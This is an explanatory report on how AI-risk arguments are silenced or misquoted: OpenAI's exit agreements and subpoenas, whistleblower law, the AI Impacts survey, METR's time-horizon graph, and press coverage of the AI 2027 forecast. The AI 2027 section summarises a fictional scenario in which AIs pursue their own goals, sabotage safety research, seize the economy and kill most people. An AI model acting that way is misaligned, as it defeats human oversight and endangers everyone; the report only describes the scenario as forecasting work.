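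### Exit agreements that put a price on criticism

Toner could speak about OpenAI after leaving its board, but many former employees could not because they had signed non-disparagement agreements, which are contractual promises not to criticise an organisation.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the ban existed. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's profits that they earned over several years. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose equity they had already earned. For long-serving employees, this could be worth millions of dollars.

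OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees by excluding them from share sales. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually turn them into cash only in sales that the company arranged. A former employee who was excluded could be left with equity they were unable to sell.

The secrecy clause also misled the public. When a former safety researcher did not criticize OpenAI, outsiders could mistake the silence for approval, without knowing that criticism might cost the researcher a large sum. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, wrote on Twitter that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superhuman AI, was one of the few who did speak out, writing when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

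Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in the spring of 2024. He said the equity he was giving up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times valued it at roughly $1.7 million. When he refused, he could not have known that OpenAI would later change its policy and let him keep the equity.

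Altman responded on 18 May, the day after Vox published its report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they make his claim that he didn't know harder to accept. Although OpenAI had never used the clause, the threat was enough to keep the people who signed it quiet.

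Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released most of them from the non-disparagement promise, keeping it only where both sides had made it, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Hilton welcomed his release but asked OpenAI to promise not to shut critics out of share sales either.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this on LessWrong in July 2024. He said that the clauses conflicted with the company's mission and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

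### The subpoenas of 2025

A company can use a lawsuit to put pressure on outside critics, who have no exit agreement with it. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. A party to an American lawsuit can send subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents, to people outside the case. NBC News reported in October that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, including the Future of Life Institute; Encode, a small advocacy group; and The Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a collection of documents about OpenAI's management.

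Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public on X that month. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53, an AI safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. He wrote that he had sent a formal objection instead of the messages and that OpenAI had not replied.

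Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to him on X that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit. Several groups had opposed OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Kwon called subpoenas an ordinary part of litigation and said deputies often deliver them.

That explanation fits some of the demands better than others. A group that files a brief in a case can expect questions about its connection to one of the parties. The question was also reasonable for the Future of Life Institute, which had received millions of dollars from Musk in its early years. It is much harder to see what a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure had to do with Calvin's messages about a safety bill.

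Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, made a similar objection. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but OpenAI had asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. He also said that insurers had turned his group down because of the subpoena. A large company can easily afford to send such a demand, but a small nonprofit may need a lawyer to answer it, even if a court would eventually have narrowed it. Sources inside the company may also stop talking to a group that could be forced to name them.

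Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, joined the criticism. He wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", after saying that he was possibly risking his whole career. Nothing suggests that OpenAI punished him for it.

### What the law protects at the end of 2026

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked the labs to stop using non-disparagement clauses to silence warnings about risk, and to let staff go public if other ways of raising a concern had failed.

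California met part of this request with SB 53, the same bill that OpenAI had asked Calvin about. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from punishing certain employees for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

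SB 53 also limits who may receive the disclosure. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public. The invented cases below show where the protection ends.

| What the author does | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that her lab skipped a test required by its own published safety framework | Yes |
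| She gives the same information to a newspaper | No, because a newspaper is not a listed recipient |
| A salesman at the lab tells the attorney general | No, though an older California law covers employees in any job who report a breach of the law to the authorities |
| The tester publishes an essay arguing that all the labs are moving too fast | No |
| A university researcher forecasts that AI will escape human control by 2030 | No, because he is not the lab's employee |

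New York's general whistleblower law covers more people. It protects current and former employees in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. But it too covers only reports to supervisors and public bodies, not disclosures to a magazine.

European law comes closest to protecting publication. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. It covers company directors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act on a report, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But it protects only people who disclose information about a breach of the law. *Decoding Intentions* contained no such information, so the directive would not have helped a European director in Toner's position.

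All these laws protect people who pass on facts about a particular employer, so they are poorly suited to essays and forecasts. An essay may contain only a judgement about facts that everyone knows. A forecast usually concerns systems that nobody has built, and its author may think the danger comes from the whole industry. More general arguments are harder to present as reports of a specific danger.

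The other protections for opinions are patchy. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so private American employers can dismiss people for what they publish unless another law forbids it. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so a researcher there who writes in support of a bill may have a better claim than one who writes only that her employer's next model will be dangerous. California courts can also dismiss, at an early stage, a weak lawsuit over someone's speech on a public issue. That helps an author whom a company sues for defamation, but OpenAI had not sued Calvin and Johnston and had only asked them for documents.

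## Two research figures quoted without their definitions: the 2022 survey of AI researchers and METR's time-horizon graph

Two of the most quoted figures in the debate about AI spread without the definitions that gave them meaning. One is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which goes back to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. The other comes from the best-known graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. The graph compares models with skilled people, but many readers took it for a record of how long an AI can work on its own.

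### What AI Impacts asked

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording of the three questions that mentioned extinction.

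| Question | What respondents had to estimate | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | The chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% |
| Control | The chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome | 162 | 10% |
| Five outcomes | How to divide 100 per cent among five long-run results of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% for "extremely bad" |

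AI Impacts published the medians and the raw data, but its web page did not say how many people had answered each question, so others had to count. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarmism, gave the number of respondents for the broad and control questions in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

The median answer to the control question was twice the median for the broad one, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts thought the gap might be noise. It also suggested that respondents might have made the well-known mistake of judging a specific story more likely than a general one.

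The estimates from the five-outcome question are conditional, because respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### From a median to "half of AI researchers"

The median answer to the control question was 10 per cent, and 81 of the 162 people who answered it gave 10 per cent or more. On the five-outcome question, 48 per cent gave an extremely bad result at least a 10 per cent chance. So the claim about "half" had some basis in the data if the writer ignored the broad question.

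Sundin dated the spread of the claim to the end of 2022 in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the news site Warp News. The claim reached a much larger audience on 24 March 2023, when The New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. In that essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it saw a 10 per cent chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology.

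Their description of the survey was better than most that followed, because it kept the phrase about permanent and severe disempowerment. But they attributed the result to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". About 700 people had taken the survey, and only 162 had answered the question about control. AI Impacts had contacted people with a paper at either conference, without selecting for top academics or company researchers, and some of them were students, according to Weiss-Blatt. The aeroplane comparison also left out disempowerment, which people could survive, because everyone aboard dies in the crash.

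Shorter versions of the claim left out more detail. Harris's website said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would "go extinct from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in TIME that half of them "give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". On Twitter, Harris put the claim beside a picture of a crashed plane, with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

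Those versions attribute the answers to the whole profession rather than to the people who answered one question, and they leave out disempowerment. The second change matters more than it seems to, because a respondent who feared that machines would make every important decision, while people lived on without any power, could give 10 per cent or more without thinking that everyone would die.

The questions also set no deadline. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe at any time in the future is a much weaker claim than the one Anthropic's Evan Hubinger made in September 2026. He put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

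People who quoted the survey as a warning seldom mentioned its optimistic results. On the five-outcome question, the median answer was 10 per cent for an extremely good result and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one. Sundin found that 110 of the 559 put the chance of an extremely good result at 50 per cent or higher, while 50 put the chance of an extremely bad one that high. He pointed out that a careless writer could use the same data to predict paradise.

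### How much the small numbers matter

Sundin's main complaint was that the control question had "a response rate of 4 percent". He got this by dividing 162 answers by 4,271 invitations. But AI Impacts had shown the question to only some of the people who took the survey, so most of those who didn't answer it had not refused to. The response rate for the whole survey was 17 per cent. Like Harris and Tegmark, Sundin had left out a part of the method that changes what the number means.

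A random sample of 162 is small but usable. If half the sample gives a certain answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162), or about 8 percentage points. So between 42 and 58 per cent of the people willing to take the survey would probably have given 10 per cent or more.

The people who never replied are a bigger problem. Suppose half of the 17 per cent who responded held the view in question. If nobody among the other 83 per cent agreed with them, the true share of everyone AI Impacts contacted would be about 9 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be about 91 per cent. Neither extreme is believable, but the answers cannot rule them out without evidence about who replies to such an email.

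Survey results can depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event, where the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the broad question beforehand. The average answer was 50.5 per cent. When AI Impacts asked researchers the original question in 2023, the average was 16.2 per cent and the median 5 per cent.

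### Objections to the survey itself

Weiss-Blatt thought the survey itself was flawed, however accurately it was quoted. She objected to the vague term "disempowerment" and the missing time frame, but most of all to the people who ran the survey. AI Impacts received its money through Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and from other funders interested in extinction risk. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, had written that AI seemed "decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Techdirt compared this to letting an anti-vaccine campaigner study vaccine safety. Weiss-Blatt called on The New York Times and TIME to correct the essays by Harari and colleagues and by Tegmark.

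Other critics objected that merely asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported in its coverage of the 2023 survey. Some of these critics, like Margaret Mitchell in her criticism of Hinton, disagreed about priorities and wanted more attention to discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

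Grace answered many of the complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, mostly with evidence from the 2023 survey. On average, 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so researchers worried about risk had no special reason to open it. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders, so that people with no strong interest in the subject would take part.

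Her best evidence concerns those who had hardly thought about the matter. AI Impacts asked its respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Committed activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the median.

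Some doubt about the missing replies remains. A researcher can find surveys about the future silly without having thought much about AI risk, and Grace knew of a few people who hadn't taken part because of their opinions. She thought there were too few of them to change the result, which is plausible but hard to check.

Another worry is that people who are not used to probabilities may write "5 per cent" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace discussed a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for odds in the form "1 in X". The answers for extinction were almost a million times lower than when people answered in percentages. She replied that only one experiment had found this, and that somebody who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. Both points are fair, but an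 effect that large is a reason to read the survey as a measure of how seriously researchers take the danger and to put little weight on the exact figure.

Grace also conceded to critics of the headlines that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, since some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. She thought AI Impacts' brief description of the 2022 survey might have contributed to the confusion. AI Impacts could also have pointed out that the essay by Harari and colleagues gave the wrong number of respondents. By May 2023 its web page listed the essay among notable citations without mentioning the error.

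### What later surveys found

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. An honest version of the "half" claim in 2023 would have quoted that range. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, which answers one of Weiss-Blatt's charges, though peer review does not make the forecasts accurate.

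The next survey's results were closer to the slogan. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got a response rate of 10 per cent and analysed 1,580 people's answers. The median answer to the broad question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Tegmark's 2023 sentence would be roughly right about this survey if it said "respondents" and mentioned disempowerment. The survey probably includes too few people from frontier labs, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

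Surveys that use other methods can give different results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded "Our survey suggests not". Its respondents described their concerns in their own words, and 8.8 per cent of the answers were about misinformation and 7.1 per cent about jobs. Open-ended answers show what people think of first. A researcher could name misinformation and also, if asked, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, so the two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest.

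Researchers can also make a definition harder to lose by building it into the question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid, with systems that match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. This leaves much less room for argument about what the 10 per cent chance refers to, though someone could still quote it without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress.

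### What METR's graph measures

METR published its graph in March 2025. It plots AI models by release date and time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the roughly 170 tasks came from software and research.

METR finds a model's time horizon by testing it on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to the results. Suppose a model's chance of success at a task is 1 ÷ (1 + t/60), where t is the number of minutes a skilled person needs. The last column of the table gives invented figures for how long the model itself runs.

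| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success | Time the model takes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80% | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50% | 5 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% | 20 minutes |

This model has a time horizon of one hour, although it never works for anything close to an hour. Readers most often go wrong by confusing the first column with the last and taking a one-hour horizon to mean that the AI can work unaided for an hour. The mistake is easy to make because "time horizon" sounds like the length of time the AI keeps working. A model may finish a day's human work in minutes, or run all night and produce nothing useful, so confusing the two can make it seem less or more capable than it is.

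The trend made the graph famous. The introduction to the interview *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now* put the horizon of current models at an hour, up from about half an hour seven months earlier and a quarter of an hour seven months before that. Readers could easily extend the line to days, months and years.

### METR's clarifications

In January 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, on the measure's limitations. He still believed in the core results, but thought that many people overstated their precision and drew unsupported conclusions from them. He first corrected the most common misreading, explaining that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate.

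Kwa used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to show how imprecise METR's figures are. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half, so it makes little sense to celebrate a model that beats the previous best by 10 per cent. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks.

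The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At that ratio, a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to about three to seven minutes. Kwa put the horizon of another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

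An employer also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Half of the attempts at a task of exactly that length would fail, and some jobs are worth automating only if a system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. METR could not estimate a horizon for 99 per cent reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2 per cent were broken, even a perfect model would appear to score below 99 per cent.

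Kwa defended the graph's long-run growth rate, with horizons doubling every six or seven months. Because the models' horizons range from seconds to hours, even a large error about one model hardly changes that rate. Continuing the trend, he expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. But in the nine months before he wrote, horizons had grown about sixfold, doubling about every three and a half months. A colleague had warned him that METR might be misjudging how much progress had sped up in 2025 because it lacked human timings for most of its longer tasks.

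Other METR staff also cautioned readers. Thompson, a journalist who interviewed some of them, quotes Sydney Von Arx telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which changed the estimates for individual models, and later corrected a fault in its statistical model that had made some recent time-horizon estimates too long. It also added answers to frequently asked questions, where it explains that the time horizon is not how long an AI can act by itself.

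In February 2026, Kwa told MIT Technology Review that he doubted such efforts would change the discussion, because people who wanted to hype the graph would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. He had reason for doubt, since the original paper had already included many of the limitations in his note, and people can easily share the graph without them.

### Critics who think the method is weak

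Some critics understood the definition and still thought the graph was a poor guide to what AI can do. METR had scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tidy tests lack, such as unclear goals or a changing setting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that in METR's own data no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half of its longer tasks. The article argued that this should have been the headline result because METR accepted that these tasks were more like real work.

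METR could answer that the models' success rates had improved at a similar speed on messy and tidy tasks, which supports the slope of the graph but not its level. Transformer's objection therefore still matters to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular engineer's job this year, even if they have read the definition carefully.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus criticised both the research and its admirers. He acknowledged that METR had made no claim about tasks in general and blamed social media posts for that generalisation. But he also suspected that companies had trained their models especially hard on software problems like those in benchmarks, in which case progress might be slower on other tasks.

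Kwa makes several of these concessions in his own note. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two, and a computer must be able to mark the answers, which makes the tasks resemble the exercises labs use to train their models. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, a rough guide to the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. If length predicts difficulty only for some kinds of work, a single time horizon cannot describe a model's general ability.

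### The developer study and its list of unsupported conclusions

In July 2025, four months after the graph, METR published a result that seemed to conflict with it. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks in their own projects, it decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. With AI, they took 19 per cent longer. They had expected to be 24 per cent faster, and even afterwards they believed AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent.

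The two results are compatible. METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly self-contained and need no knowledge of an existing project, while these programmers were working on code they had known for years. A person using AI also spends time writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. Kwa's note says that anyone converting a time horizon into a speedup has to measure all of that.

METR seems to have foreseen that people would stretch the finding. Its announcement included a table of conclusions under the words "we do not provide evidence that", with a reason beside each. METR said it had no evidence that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers, because it did not claim that its 16 programmers were typical. It had no evidence about people in other fields, because it had not studied them. It also had no evidence that AI in the near future would fail to help in exactly the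 same setting, because the technology had been improving fast. And it left open whether existing tools could help these programmers if the programmers used them better.

METR wrote out the headlines that its results don't support. In an ordinary paragraph about limitations, readers are told that a sample was "small and specialised" and have to work out for themselves which headlines that rules out.

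Some of the press kept within those limits. Reuters said in its headline that AI slowed down "some experienced software developers", and TechCrunch said that AI coding tools "may not speed up every developer". The Register said in its headline that the tools "make developers slower", which is the first conclusion on METR's list. Three headlines are too few to show how well the list worked. The two careful headlines may owe their qualifiers more to METR's title for the study, which specified experienced open-source developers, than to the list.

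The warning about future systems soon mattered, because in February 2026 METR said that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI than a year earlier. It could not measure the change well, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. The 19 per cent finding still described the tools of early 2025, but people who kept quoting it without the date were making a claim about tools METR had not tested.

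## AI 2027: a scenario whose title was read as a prediction

METR could point to a definition that its readers had missed, but Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had a harder time because the date that readers took too literally was in their title. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 3 April 2025, he, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. Many readers concluded that the team was sure superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. When the team gave later dates the following winter, newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the end of the world.

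### What happens in the scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems become steadily better at programming. Early in 2027 the systems are close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. An "intelligence explosion" follows, in which AIs do research that produces better AIs, which do research even faster. By December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence.

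OpenBrain's AIs have also developed goals of their own, and staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, which the team thought more likely, the company carries on, the AIs gradually take control of the economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and its AIs turn out to be aligned. Neither ending has AI wiping out humanity in 2027.

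In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland described how the team worked. He wrote a first draft in early 2024, and Kokotajlo supplied much of the overall story. Thomas Larsen, who had done research at MIRI, joined them that summer. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

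Lifland said people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen. A concrete story gives critics something to dispute, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The team had to give its fictional AIs a specific goal, for example, and Lifland recalled thinking it had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

### Why the most likely year came before the median

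A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can divide the probability among many years. The result is a probability distribution. Its mode is the single most likely year, and its median is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some advanced AI system:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
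|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80 per cent chance that the system will arrive in some other year or never.

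Forecasts about AI often have this shape, because a system can't arrive before today but could take decades. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) contains forecasts for the full automation of coding. Lifland gave it a 10 per cent chance by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070. His median was less than three years after his 10 per cent date and more than forty years before his 90 per cent date.

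When the scenario came out, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but had moved to 2028 by publication, when Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

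Alexander explained at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team had kept the year because it was still the one Kokotajlo thought most likely and would be "annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Lifland also said that moving the events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

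### The forecasts by date and milestone

The team has published dates for several milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. AGI is a higher bar than either because it covers almost all mental work.

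The table gives medians unless otherwise noted. The AGI dates up to January 2026 come from a post the team wrote to correct press reports. Lifland gave his two dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher on social media. The rest come from the August update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| When they gave the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
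|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at publication | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | About 2030 |
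| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (team's range) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (team's range) |

These forecasts are not perfectly comparable. In August 2026 the team decided that its dates would assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the team's supplementary material had until then implied that the team allowed for such delays, although some members had not.

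The forecasts moved to later dates during 2025, partly because Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the story. Critics had also found errors in the team's forecasting model. Lifland credited Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal with pointing out real problems, and correcting the model helped move his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again, at first because AI coding agents improved faster than the team had expected. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The team calculated that this put the real speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent.

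### The stories about a delayed doomsday

At the end of December 2025, the team released a new computer model for forecasting AI progress. The Guardian's headline in January was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". News sites in other countries retold the story in even stronger terms. Dnes.bg in Bulgaria ran *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed"), and Antena 3 in Romania ran *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon").

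All these articles gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Their headlines reported that the destruction of humanity had been delayed, although the articles themselves noted that the new forecast gave no date for it. They also quoted a much less dramatic post in which Kokotajlo said that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and were now "a bit longer still".

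Some headlines also got the original story wrong. Inc wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027". A headline in tportal's Croatian article *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* said he had warned of the end of the world by 2027, although the article gave the correct date, 2030. Antena 3 wrote that the AI would kill people in the mid-2030s, probably because it mistranslated "mid-2030".

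On 27 January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that they were once confident of a 2027 date. They also said that several papers had wrongly compared the old mode with a date from the new model. In the invented forecast above, a reporter who quoted the mode one year and the median the next would report a two-year delay even though the forecaster's probabilities had not changed.

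The new model's date was not strictly a median either, because the model's website displayed the result of setting every input to its median value, which can differ from the median of the model's results. Suppose a project has two independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so setting both steps to their medians gives a total of two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, and the median total is eleven years.

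The website had also used Lifland's inputs by default, and the Guardian, the Independent, The Washington Post and the Mirror presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. A note on the site identified the inputs as Lifland's. The team has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's.

The strongest complaint is that people compared the wrong dates. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. A reader who saw "2027" replaced by "2034" would have assumed a delay of seven years. The specialist press made the same comparison. The Japanese editor 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, warned that the dates were only representative values from a probability model, but still reported that the forecast had slipped about four years from 2027.

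The complaint about confidence is weaker, at least against the Guardian. The retellings all described 2027 as the team's "most likely" guess, and two added that some members had expected it to take longer. The forecasters did push back their dates, so a newspaper that reported only that would have been right.

The team accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because they had not made their old medians or new mode very prominent. In the comments on the clarifying post, they said they had emailed every publication's contact address and received one reply, which denied that anything was wrong. A reader with experience of such disputes advised them to write to the reporters and editors by name.

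### Whether the title invited the misreading

The website described the story as one of many possible futures and called predicting the course of superhuman AI an "impossible task". But it also called the story the team's "best guess" and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy". Although the title does not state that AGI will arrive in 2027, a reader who saw those phrases under it could reasonably conclude that the team expected AGI that year. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been the mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The note came too late for most of the scenario's early readers, though the Guardian's reporter could have read it.

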